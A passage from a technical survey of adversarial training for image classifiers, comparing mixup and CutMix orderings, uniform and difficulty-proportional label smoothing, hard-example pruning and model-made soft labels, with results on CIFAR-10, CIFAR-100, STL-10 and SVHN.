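- **Mix then attack.** The trainer blends the images first, and PGD perturbs the blend. The network trains on $x_m+\delta$.
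- **Attack then mix.** PGD perturbs each image separately, and the trainer blends the results into $m(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-m)(x_j+\delta_j)$.
- **Attack through the mix.** The formula is the same, but PGD chooses $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ together, to raise the loss on the blend.

Rice and colleagues mixed the training images and then attacked the blends. Lamb and colleagues (2019) attacked the images before mixing them in their Interpolated Adversarial Training, which also trains on blends of clean images. Bunk and colleagues proposed computing the attack by backpropagating through the mixing step.

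Attacking images before blending them gives a weaker training attack than attacking the blend. Suppose PGD changes every pixel value in a photograph of a cat and one of a dog by 8 levels, and the trainer then blends them with $m=0.7$. The blend changes by 8 levels where the two changes have the same sign, but by only $0.7\times8-0.3\times8=3.2$ levels where they have opposite signs. PGD also didn't choose either change to fool the network on the blend.

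Attacking after augmentation also worked better in experiments with other augmentations. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that augmenting before the attack works significantly better, because pasting patches into an image afterwards destroys part of the perturbation. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also reports that this order improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

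For a fixed mixing ratio, PGD can reach the same images whether it perturbs two images before mixing them or perturbs the mixed image directly. Perturbing the two images by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ changes the mix by $m\delta_i+(1-m)\delta_j$, which never exceeds the budget, and setting $\delta_i=\delta_j=\delta$ produces any perturbation $\delta$ available when mixing first. The steps also match, because the gradients for $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are positive multiples of the same gradient and PGD uses only the sign. Bunk and colleagues argue that perturbing the images before mixing gives PGD a larger space to search, but this is true only in the full method, where PGD also adjusts the mixing ratio.

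### When the label no longer fits the mixture

A blend's label depends only on the mixing ratio, so a perturbation can make it wrong. Bunk and colleagues give a geometric example. If $\delta_i=-c\,(x_j-x_i)$ for some $c>0$ and $\delta_j$ is negligible, the perturbed blend becomes

$$m(1+c)\,x_i+\big(1-m(1+c)\big)\,x_j ,$$

as if the mixing ratio were $m(1+c)$. With $m=0.8$ and $c=0.25$, the result is the original photograph of the cat, but the label still gives "dog" a probability of 0.2.

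This case must be very rare, because at a budget of 8/255 the two photographs would have to differ by no more than 32 levels in every pixel value. Bunk and colleagues likewise argue that a perturbation is unlikely to line up with the difference between two images in so many dimensions.

They tried to correct the label by measuring where the perturbed blend lies between its two endpoints. On a WRN-34, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.69% with this correction and 52.64% without it. This result is little evidence about the correction, though, because the algorithm as printed measures the position between the two *perturbed* images, which always equals the mixing ratio.

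A perturbation can also change the features of a blend without moving it noticeably towards either photograph, and the geometric correction doesn't fix the resulting mismatch between features and label. Suppose a blend is labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. If the network predicts these probabilities, its loss is 0.61. If the attack strengthens cat features until the prediction is 0.99 cat and 0.01 dog, the loss rises to 1.39. The attack may thus succeed by making the cat easier to recognise, and training then teaches the network to be less sure of it. Strengthening dog features could raise the loss further, to 3.23 for the reverse prediction, but PGD follows the local gradient, which won't always lead in that direction.

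### Mixup without weight averaging

Mixup usually draws its mixing ratio from a beta distribution with a single parameter $\alpha$. About two thirds of the blends contain at most 10% of one of the two images at $\alpha=0.2$, compared with about an eighth at $\alpha=1.4$. Rice and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that 1.4 worked best. At that setting, robust test error kept falling during training, although the curve was much noisier than with other methods. Mixup therefore reduced robust overfitting, but the resulting network was not significantly better than one obtained by early stopping.

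Bunk and colleagues compared all three orders on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They tuned the training settings for the no-mixing baseline. They evaluated with a shortened version of AutoAttack, which gave almost the same result as the full version on their best model. Their version of attack-then-mix omits the clean blends that Lamb and colleagues included.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-100) | Robust accuracy (short AutoAttack) |
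|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Attack then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Attack through the mix, fixed ratio | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Attack through the mix, adjusted ratio | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Mixing first gains 2.1 points under PGD but loses 0.2 under AutoAttack and almost 5 points of clean accuracy. The full method gains 4.2 points under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack. On the larger WRN-34, it gains 0.7 points. In most cases, the gradient-free Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, so the smaller gain under AutoAttack is probably real.

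The 1.1-point difference between mixing first and attacking through the mix at a fixed ratio must come from details of the search, such as its starting points, or from variation between runs, since a larger search space can't explain it.

On CIFAR-100, mixing first gained 3.6 points under PGD-100, and the full method gained 4.2. Bunk and colleagues suggest that mixing matters more on CIFAR-100 because each class has 500 training images, compared with 5,000 on CIFAR-10. But these gains are reported without AutoAttack results, and on CIFAR-10 at least two thirds of the PGD gain disappeared under AutoAttack.

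### CutMix and weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues obtained much larger gains by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which ReBAT also uses. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and measured robust accuracy with the same combination of attacks that Gowal and colleagues used. Their best single augmentation was CutMix, which replaces a rectangle in one image with the corresponding part of another and mixes the labels in proportion to area.

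CutMix helped only when combined with averaging, where it reached 57.5%, compared with 54.4% for the usual padding and random cropping. Without averaging, its best checkpoint reached about 52.5%, below the 53.7% from padding and cropping.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the difference by treating weight averaging as a way to combine many snapshots of one network. This works best if the snapshots are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix keeps robust accuracy steady after the learning-rate cut, so the later snapshots remain worth including. On the 10,000 test images, three snapshots from one run each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. With padding and cropping, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, and averaging over too many of them lowers robust accuracy.

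Soft labels could contribute by keeping the snapshots from deteriorating, but several augmentations that leave the label one-hot also benefit from averaging:

| Augmentation (all with weight averaging) | Labels | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and cropping | One-hot | 54.44% |
| RandAugment | One-hot | 55.46% |
| Mixup | Mixed | 55.62% |
| AutoAugment | One-hot | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without three harmful operations | One-hot | 56.51% |
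| CutMix | Mixed | 57.50% |
| CutMix with the reduced RandAugment | Mixed | 58.09% |

AutoAugment and RandAugment apply transformations such as rotations and colour changes to a single image. They do about as well as mixup, and the reduced version of RandAugment does better, so a gain of 2 points doesn't require mixed labels. Mixed labels don't guarantee a larger gain either, since mixup and CutMix mix labels by the same principle but differ by almost 2 points. Measuring what the labels add would require training on CutMix images labelled only with the class of the larger part.

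Rebuffi and colleagues attribute CutMix's advantage to how it changes the images. Blending two photographs damages fine detail throughout the image, whereas pasting a patch leaves the detail on both sides of its border intact. The three operations they removed from RandAugment fit this explanation. Inverting the colours, for example, did 5 to 7 points worse than the median operation. Mixup also worked best at $\alpha=0.2$, where most blends stay close to one of the originals, while CutMix worked best with large patches.

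CutMix with averaging also gained 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 with the WRN-28-10, 2.6 with a much larger network, and 2.0 on Tiny ImageNet. It gained only 0.5 on SVHN, which Rebuffi and colleagues expected because the house-number photographs often show several digits, making a pasted digit confusing. They found no gradient masking in their checks. Square Attack found no additional adversarial examples, using more than 50 attack steps made no difference, and robust accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew.

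Extra data changes the effect of CutMix. With 500,000 added web images, CutMix lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.1% to 62.1% but raised the larger WRN-70-16's from 65.9% to 66.6%. Rebuffi and colleagues think the smaller network lacks the capacity to use both the web images and the mixed images.

### Recipes with generated images

The models that led the RobustBench leaderboard in early 2023 used label smoothing but not image mixing. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained with TRADES and weight averaging on up to 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, conditioned on class labels. Their largest network reached 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. They used a smoothing share of 0.1 ($\lambda\approx0.9$) throughout.

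They also trained a WRN-28-10 without label smoothing. With one million generated images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.83% with one-hot labels and 63.35% with smoothing at $\lambda\approx0.9$. Stronger smoothing lowered it to 63.27%, then 63.12%, and finally 62.87% at $\lambda\approx0.6$, barely above the result for one-hot labels. Five runs of the standard recipe had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the best gain, 0.52 points, is probably not due to chance. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90.40% to 91.12%.

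The gain from label smoothing and image mixing is modest compared with the gains from other training choices. Training with one million generated images raised the best robust accuracy from 54.4% to 63.4%. With five million, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 added 1.6 points.

These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that mild smoothing works by preventing robust overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues say they used smoothing in all their experiments, yet without generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from a peak of 54.4% to 45.3% by the end of training. With 500,000 or more generated images, the decline practically disappeared. The half-point gain from smoothing was measured with one million, where there was hardly any robust overfitting left to prevent. Better calibration, as Pang and colleagues proposed, is a more natural explanation for the gain.

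Two differences might explain why smoothing helped here when Gowal and colleagues found it harmful on pseudo-labels. Wang, Pang and colleagues probably had cleaner labels, because they knew which class they had asked the generator for and kept only the fifth of the images in each class that a separate classifier scored highest. They also smoothed all labels, whereas Gowal and colleagues mixed smoothed pseudo-labels with one-hot originals. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

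With one million generated images, no augmentation beat padding, cropping and flipping under AutoAttack. CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, and IDBH, which Li and Spratling designed for adversarial training in 2023, reached 63.24%. Without extra data, IDBH beat all the other augmentations in this comparison, including CutMix. Like AutoAugment and RandAugment, IDBH transforms one image at a time, so it has no second label to mix in. Its success is further evidence that augmentation can improve robustness without soft labels.

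Other researchers had reported that CutMix works with generated images, and Wang, Pang and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the implementation. A larger network might also change the result, as it did for Rebuffi and colleagues.

### Single-step and federated training

Mild smoothing seems to help by a similar amount in training against one-step attacks, which takes much less computation than training against PGD. Pang and colleagues tested $\lambda\approx0.9$ with two such methods on a WRN-34-10. FastAT takes one FGSM step from a random starting point, and FreeAT uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.06% to 44.50% with FastAT and from 45.66% to 45.91% with FreeAT, while clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points in both cases.

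These gains are too small to matter much, but they show that smoothing need not cause gradient masking in one-step training. With FastAT, the gap between accuracy under PGD-10 and under AutoAttack was 4.4 points without smoothing and 4.3 with it. Naseer and colleagues found severe masking after one-step training, but they gave the true class a weight of only 0.25 and started the attack much further from the image. Smoothing isn't standard in one-step training. The recipe in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) leaves the labels one-hot, though it otherwise follows Pang and colleagues.

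In federated learning, several clients train on their own data and send only their model's weights to a server, which combines them. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) uses soft labels for adversarial training in this setting. Each client trains a modified ResNet-18 on PGD examples and noisy images with smoothed labels.

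Clients may have very different data, which is the hardest problem here. When each client had images from only two CIFAR-10 classes, clean accuracy fell from 66.2% to 26.7% and robust accuracy from 51.5% to about 25%. Giving every client part of a shared, balanced data set raised clean accuracy to 70.1% and robust accuracy to 54.8%. Soft labels were used both with and without the shared data, so the improvement came from the shared images.

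The other main comparisons by Dang and colleagues don't isolate the labels. Training on all the data in one place, they reached 67.96% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 18.41% for an earlier method, but they changed the architecture, the training images and the labels together. FGSM is also a weak attack. Their other attacks were PGD, CW and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. They report 83.0% accuracy under DeepFool, higher than the 77.08% on clean images. If both figures describe the same network and count the same images, the attack was not working. They also add noise to the test images to disrupt the perturbations, which makes it even harder to tell what the soft labels contribute.

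## Should hard examples get softer labels?

Uniform smoothing softens every label equally, although some images are much harder for a network to classify than others. Several groups have found that these hard examples contribute to robust overfitting. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee et al., 2025) proposes giving the hardest images the softest labels. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under A3 by 2.2 points, while uniform smoothing of the same average strength raised it by 0.2. But more than half of the gain also appears when hard examples are given less weight in the loss instead, and the explanation based on non-robust features relies on an assumed model of the data.

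### Which images are hard?

Lee and colleagues count how often the network misclassifies each training image during the first 90 epochs. They use the unperturbed images because perturbations vary across training methods and epochs.

Other researchers measure difficulty under attack. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) uses the share of epochs in which the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. The ranking was similar across random starting points, training methods and architectures, so difficulty seems to depend largely on the image. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranks images by their average loss under attack. The easiest images in a class look similar, while the hardest are varied, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled.

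### Why attacks make hard images harder

Lee and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that has weights of length 1. If an image lies at distance $d$ on the correct side of the decision boundary, its loss gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-d)=1/(1+e^{d})$, which serves as a measure of difficulty. An attack moves the image a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary. Theorem 2 states that for a hard image at $d_1$ and an easy one at $d_2>d_1$, the attack widens the difference in difficulty,

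$$\sigma(-d_1)-\sigma(-d_2)\;<\;\sigma(-(d_1-\varepsilon))-\sigma(-(d_2-\varepsilon)),$$

as long as $\varepsilon<(d_1+d_2)/2$. With $d_1=0.5$, $d_2=4$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the hard image's value rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and the easy one's only from 0.02 to 0.05. The curve is almost flat far from the boundary, so the attack barely affects the easy image. The theorem covers only hard images that the classifier gets right before the attack.

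Real networks behaved similarly. When Lee and colleagues raised the training budget from 0 to 8/255, the average error grew considerably on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images but stayed small on the 10,000 easiest.

### What happens without the hard images

If hard images harm robustness, removing them should help. The table shows adversarial training on different parts of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

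| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A3) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| Only the 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Only the 10,000 hardest | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hardest images are still useful, despite the result in the last row. Ordinary training on them alone gave 77.60% clean accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the easiest images. They contain patterns that help classify new photographs, but adversarial training at 8/255 can't use those patterns. At 2/255, adversarial training on the same number of hard images reached 22.54% robust accuracy, so what counts as too hard depends on the perturbation budget.

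Lee and colleagues also trained a network without the 5,000 hardest images. It classified almost none of them correctly under attack, but accuracy on them reached up to 100% when they were in the training set. Accuracy on easy images was high even when they were held out. The near-zero score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and colleagues had selected the hard images because a network keeps getting them wrong even while it trains on them.

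The timing is better evidence. After the learning-rate cut, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images just as it began to fall on test images, while accuracy on the easy images hardly moved.

The hardest images come mostly from a few classes, so removing them also changes the mix of classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of all images raised accuracy under A3 from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Part of the benefit of pruning may therefore come from the change in class mix.

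Liu and colleagues trained on sets of 10,000 images, each with equal numbers from every class, so class balance does not explain the overfitting they found. The easiest images produced no robust overfitting, random ones produced the usual amount, and the hardest produced more, along with very poor test accuracy. The effect grew with the perturbation budget.

Dong and colleagues combined pruning with early stopping and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 raised it from 48.12% to 48.24% with PGD training and from 48.18% to 49.35% with TRADES, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 and 3.6 points, respectively. Removing about 30% of the images ended robust overfitting in PGD training, while removing random images did not. Hard examples thus seem to affect the decline in robust accuracy late in training more than its peak.

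Giving hard images more weight appears to be a mistake. In tests by Dong and colleagues, GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images on which PGD succeeds quickly, had 59.51% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 52.07% for plain adversarial training, but 32.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.12%.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to contradict this. Robust overfitting persisted when they removed images with a large loss and disappeared when they removed images with a small one. But they sorted images by current loss, and most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became small only after the learning-rate cut. That group would include hard images the network had just memorised. Their large-loss result is also consistent with the pruning experiments if Yu, Han and colleagues removed too few images.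 When Lee and colleagues pruned the 5,000 hardest images, final accuracy under A3 rose only from 46.07% to 48.81%, still well below the best checkpoint.

### A model with memorisation features

To explain why hard images do harm, Lee and colleagues extend the Gaussian model of Tsipras and colleagues. A normal example has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(\beta\eta y,1),\qquad x_{d+1}=0.$$

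The attack budget $\varepsilon$ lies between the two means, $\beta\eta<\varepsilon<\eta$, so an attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong feature $x_0$. A hard example has the same weak features but lacks the strong one ($x_0=0$). It also has a memorisation feature, $x_{d+1}$, with mean $\eta y$ in the training set and $\beta\eta y$ in new data. A hard example therefore behaves much like the look-alikes in the AVmixup paper.

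With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, Lee and colleagues derive the weights

$$w_0=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_1=\dots=w_d=0,\qquad w_{d+1}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}.$$

Adding hard examples moves weight from the robust feature to the memorisation feature. This lowers both clean and robust accuracy on new normal examples (Theorem 6). It raises clean accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them (Theorem 7). If normal examples are common enough to start with, overall clean accuracy rises with $n$ while robust accuracy falls, as in the pruning experiment.

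The proofs depend on the doubtful assumption that the classifier adds a constant $b\neq0$ to its score. The two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so nothing in the model would lead training to choose a non-zero constant. On a new normal example the memorisation feature is zero, so the score is $w_0x_0+b$. If $b=0$, shrinking $w_0$ never changes the sign of the score, and the number of hard examples has no effect on accuracy. With $\eta=2$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $b=0.5$, robust accuracy on normal examples falls from 81% without hard examples to 79% with equal numbers of hard and normal examples. With $b=0$ it is 84% in both cases.

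A more natural explanation for the harm would be that the attacker *adds* the memorisation feature, with the wrong sign, to normal images. The derivation excludes this because its attack affects $x_{d+1}$ only in hard examples. If the attacker can change every feature of every image, as an $L_\infty$ attack can, memorising does hurt normal examples. But with the loss in the proof, training then gives the memorisation feature positive weight only if hard examples make up more than $\varepsilon/\eta$ of the training set, which is half in this example. Lee and Chung's proof avoids the same difficulty by restricting the training attack.

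### From a threshold to a sliding scale

Pruning requires choosing how many images to remove. On CIFAR-10, the benefit peaked at about 20% and then declined, and the best cut-off changed with the budget. Lee and colleagues therefore smoothed the labels of the hardest images instead, with $\lambda=0.9$. Robust accuracy rose about as much as with pruning, and clean accuracy fell less. Smoothing only the labels of the easiest images lowered robust accuracy.

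Theorem 9 is meant to justify a sliding scale. Image $i$ now has a robust feature of strength $\alpha_i$ and a memorisation feature of strength $\gamma_i$, which is larger when $\alpha_i$ is smaller. The theorem says that the best true-class weight $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $\alpha_i$. Its proof looks for the labels that minimise $w_{d+1}-w_0$, which, apart from a positive factor, is

$$\sum_i(2\lambda_i-1)(\gamma_i-\alpha_i),\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda_i\le1.$$

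The sum is linear in each $\lambda_i$, so its best value is at one end of its range, 1 if the robust feature is stronger and ½ if it is weaker. For images with $\alpha=0.9$, $0.6$ and $0.3$ and $\gamma=1-\alpha$, the best weights are 1, 1 and ½, which are not proportional to $\alpha$. With two classes, a weight of ½ gives no information about the class, so the proof supports a rule much like pruning. A sliding scale has to be justified on practical grounds, because nobody knows exactly which images lack robust features and a gradual rule reduces the harm from errors near the threshold.

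### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

The method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), starts with 90 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. The trainer then rescales the error counts so that the easiest image has a difficulty $s_i$ of 0 and the hardest has 1, and sets the true-class weight to

$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda_{\min})\,s_i,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the weight for the hardest image. The other classes share the rest equally. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues used $\lambda_{\min}=0.5$. If the network never misclassified the easiest image and always misclassified the hardest, the labels are:

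| Epochs misclassified (of 90) | Difficulty | Weight of the true class | Weight of each other class | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no finite value |
| 18 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 4.4 |
| 45 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 2.2 |

Even the hardest image's label gives the true class nine times the probability of any other class, so training still encourages the network to memorise the image, though with less confidence. The average weight on CIFAR-10 was about 0.9, so the average difficulty was about 0.2.

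### Results under A3

Lee and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 110 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. They applied each remedy from epoch 90 on, pruned the hardest 10%, and set the uniform smoothing to match the average strength of DPLS. STL-10 has larger photographs and only 5,000 labelled training images. All figures are robust accuracies under A3 at 8/255.

| Data set and training | One-hot labels | Pruning | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
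|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05% | 29.01% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| STL-10, PGD | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16% | 34.91% | 33.99% | 36.06% |
| SVHN, PGD | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
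| SVHN, TRADES | 47.46% | 47.79% | 46.37% | 49.05% |

DPLS did best in every row, beating uniform smoothing by 1.2 to 3.6 points. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, it lost almost no clean accuracy (87.13%, compared with 87.19%). In that setting, accuracy under A3 rose by 3.5 points in the five hardest classes and by 1.0 in the other five. With TRADES, the hard classes gained only 0.6 points.

The appendices report one result per setting, without repeated runs or error bars. Other papers in this literature report standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points, so a 2-point lead on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be chance. Results on STL-10 may vary more because its training set is small.

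Tuning is a larger concern, because Lee and colleagues set $\lambda_{\min}$ separately for each data set and training method, from 0.1 to 0.7, but report no such search for uniform smoothing. The average smoothing strengths also match only roughly outside CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with PGD training, for example, the average true-class weight was 0.862 with DPLS and 0.9 with uniform smoothing. Uniform smoothing also started at epoch 90, so it was applied for only 20 epochs. Pang and colleagues smoothed labels throughout training and still gained less than one point, though under a different attack.

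DPLS is not very sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, accuracy under A3 was 53.17% at $\lambda_{\min}=0.7$, 54.29% at 0.3 and 53.92% at 0.1. The main experiment did not use the best of these values. Difficulty scores from only ten epochs gave 53.34%. Three other measures of difficulty gave between 52.73% and 53.38%, all better than one-hot labels.

On SVHN, the measured gains again depended on the attack. With PGD training, uniform smoothing gained 13.3 points under PGD but only 3.2 under A3, and DPLS gained 23.7 under PGD but only 6.8 under A3. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore gradient masking, as Lee and colleagues partly acknowledge. They tried to reduce it by using soft labels only for the weight updates and keeping the original labels for the training attack. The one-hot network already had a 17.7-point gap between the two attacks, and soft labels widened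 it. Pruning without soft labels gained 5.7 points under A3.

On CIFAR-10, the gain from DPLS doesn't seem to come from gradient masking, because DPLS also raised accuracy under the gradient-free RayS attack, by 1.0 point with PGD training and 1.3 points with TRADES.

### How much do the soft labels add?

Lee and colleagues also tested a version that leaves every label one-hot and gives hard images less weight in the loss, using the same difficulty scores. With PGD training, this raised accuracy under A3 from 51.80% to 53.20%, compared with 54.03% for DPLS. With TRADES, it raised accuracy from 54.08% to 54.88%, compared with 55.19% for DPLS. Soft labels thus add 0.8 points over reweighting with PGD training and 0.3 with TRADES. They also preserve clean accuracy better, by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

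Results at smaller perturbation budgets suggest that DPLS does more than limit the harm from hard images. At 2/255, pruning these images lowered accuracy under A3 from 83.04% to 82.70%, while DPLS raised it to 84.51%. If the hard images did no net harm at this budget, DPLS must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the network learn from them without being trained toward full confidence.

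Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with three other remedies for robust overfitting, all of which use a network's predictions as training targets. Temporal ensembling comes from *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*.

| Method (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94% | 57.52% | 52.94% |
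| Temporal ensembling | 85.83% | 58.31% | 52.84% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 88.28% | 57.93% | 53.49% |
| DPLS | 86.17% | 58.14% | 53.98% |
| DPLS with weight averaging | 87.14% | 60.07% | 55.91% |

DPLS leads distillation by half a point, which is too little to rank them from single runs. When both use weight averaging, the lead grows to 2.4 points. The gains over one-hot labels are only approximate, because the remedies ran for 200 epochs and the one-hot figures in the first row come from the 110-epoch experiment.

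DPLS added less to stronger or more elaborate training methods. Under A3, it added 0.6 points to adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images, and 1.0 to MART, which emphasises misclassified images. It added 0.6 to robust self-training on a million generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues gained about as much from uniform smoothing with generated images, but Lee and colleagues did not include uniform smoothing in these comparisons. It is therefore unknown whether the labels need to follow difficulty when these methods are used.

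### Are non-robust features to blame?

Lee and colleagues infer that networks learn non-robust features from hard images, but they never measure which features a network learns. They base the inference on the finding that training on hard images raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, as non-robust features do in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Ordinary training also succeeds on hard images alone, while adversarial training fails, which suggests the same explanation.

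They also argue that only a memorisation feature can explain the held-out images. They reason that if hard images had robust features, a network trained on the other 45,000 images should recognise them, and if they had only non-robust features, adversarial training could not fit them. They overlook that an image may have robust features that hardly any other image in its class shares, or robust features of the wrong class.

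*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of atypical training images on CIFAR-100. An image counted as atypical if networks classified it correctly much more often when they had trained on it than when they had not. About 40% of the training images did. As a ResNet-18 memorised these images, its clean accuracy on similar test images rose to nearly 40%, while its accuracy under PGD stayed at about 10%. Including all the atypical images in training, rather than none, also lowered accuracy under PGD on typical test images from 52% to 44%.

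Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to visible resemblance between classes. One plate in the training set looks much like an apple, and a network that memorises it as "plate" will have trouble with apples. The network's internal representations of different classes became more alike as the number of atypical images grew, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that visible features caused the damage.

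Dong and colleagues came closer to testing this. They took the best checkpoint from adversarial training and continued training with attacks aimed mainly at one class, such as "airplane". Robust accuracy on airplanes then fell markedly, but not when they used only easy images. They conclude that the attack can add robust airplane features to an ambiguous image, and that the network then learns to associate those features with another class. This resembles the shortcut that Wang and colleagues proposed, except that the features are robust.

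The two explanations are more similar than they seem. Features count as robust on average over all images, so an attacker can still easily reverse a robust feature in an ambiguous photograph. None of these experiments separates the two kinds of feature in hard images.

### The opposite rule

An earlier method, customised adversarial training, gave softer labels to *easier* images. In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) raise each image's training budget for as long as the network withstands the attack, and soften the label in proportion to that budget. They reason that an image pushed as far as the decision boundary should have an uncertain label. They reported 73% accuracy under PGD and 71% under the CW attack on CIFAR-10. Both figures exceed the best AutoAttack result that Wang, Pang and colleagues later reached with generated images, so they probably overstate the network's robustness.

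*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) applies a similar rule to whole classes, giving hard classes sharper labels and easy classes smoother ones. On CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy under PGD in the hardest classes and slightly raised the average. The result doesn't directly contradict DPLS, because a hard class also contains easy images. But DPLS gives hard classes softer labels on average, and when combined with PGD training, it still improved accuracy under the stronger A3 attack most in those classes.

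## Do labels made by a model work better than uniform ones?

Uniform smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, so in the label for a photograph of a cat, "ship" gets as much as "dog". Labels made from a network's predictions can reflect which classes look alike and can differ from image to image. In the most direct comparison on CIFAR-10, labels made by a model beat uniform smoothing under AutoAttack by 1.2 to 1.6 points at the best checkpoint and by more than 5 points at the end of training. But weight averaging gives part of this gain without changing the labels, and labels from an overconfident model can make robust overfitting worse.

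### Four ways to make the labels

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or ship, and assigns these classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a photograph of a cat. A uniformly smoothed label that also gives cat 0.6 would give dog and ship 0.2 each.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with weight averaging. Their method uses two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained on ordinary images. A summary of the method, AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, describes the loss as a weighted sum of three terms, which we can write as

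$$L=a\,H(e_y,p)+b\,D(r,p)+c\,D(s,p).$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy with the one-hot label $e_y$, $D$ is a distillation loss, and $p$ is the prediction of the network being trained. The robust teacher predicts $r$ and the standard teacher predicts $s$. If $D$ is also a cross-entropy and the weights add up to 1, minimizing this loss is the same as training on the single soft label $a\,e_y+b\,r+c\,s$. Suppose $a=0.5$ and $b=c=0.25$, the robust teacher makes the prediction above, and the standard teacher predicts 0.98 cat, 0.02 dog and 0 ship. The label is then 0.895 cat, 0.08 dog and 0.025 ship.

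Temporal ensembling needs no separate teacher. Yinpeng Dong, Ke Xu and colleagues (a different group from Dong, Liu and Shang, who proposed rectified labels) brought it into adversarial training in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. For each training image, the trainer keeps a running average $m$ of the network's past predictions and updates it once per epoch, with a weight of 0.9 on the old average and 0.1 on the new prediction. The loss on the perturbed image is

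$$L=-\ln p_y+w\,\|p-\hat m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat m$ is the average rescaled to add up to 1. The label itself stays one-hot, but the second term penalises any departure from past predictions. Its weight $w$ rises gradually to 30. At that strength, if $\hat m$ is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is lowest at about 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09. The one-hot label can therefore raise the network's confidence only slightly at a time.

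Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, replace the label itself. Each image starts with its one-hot label as the target $t$. After a set number of epochs, the trainer begins to update the target with the network's predictions,

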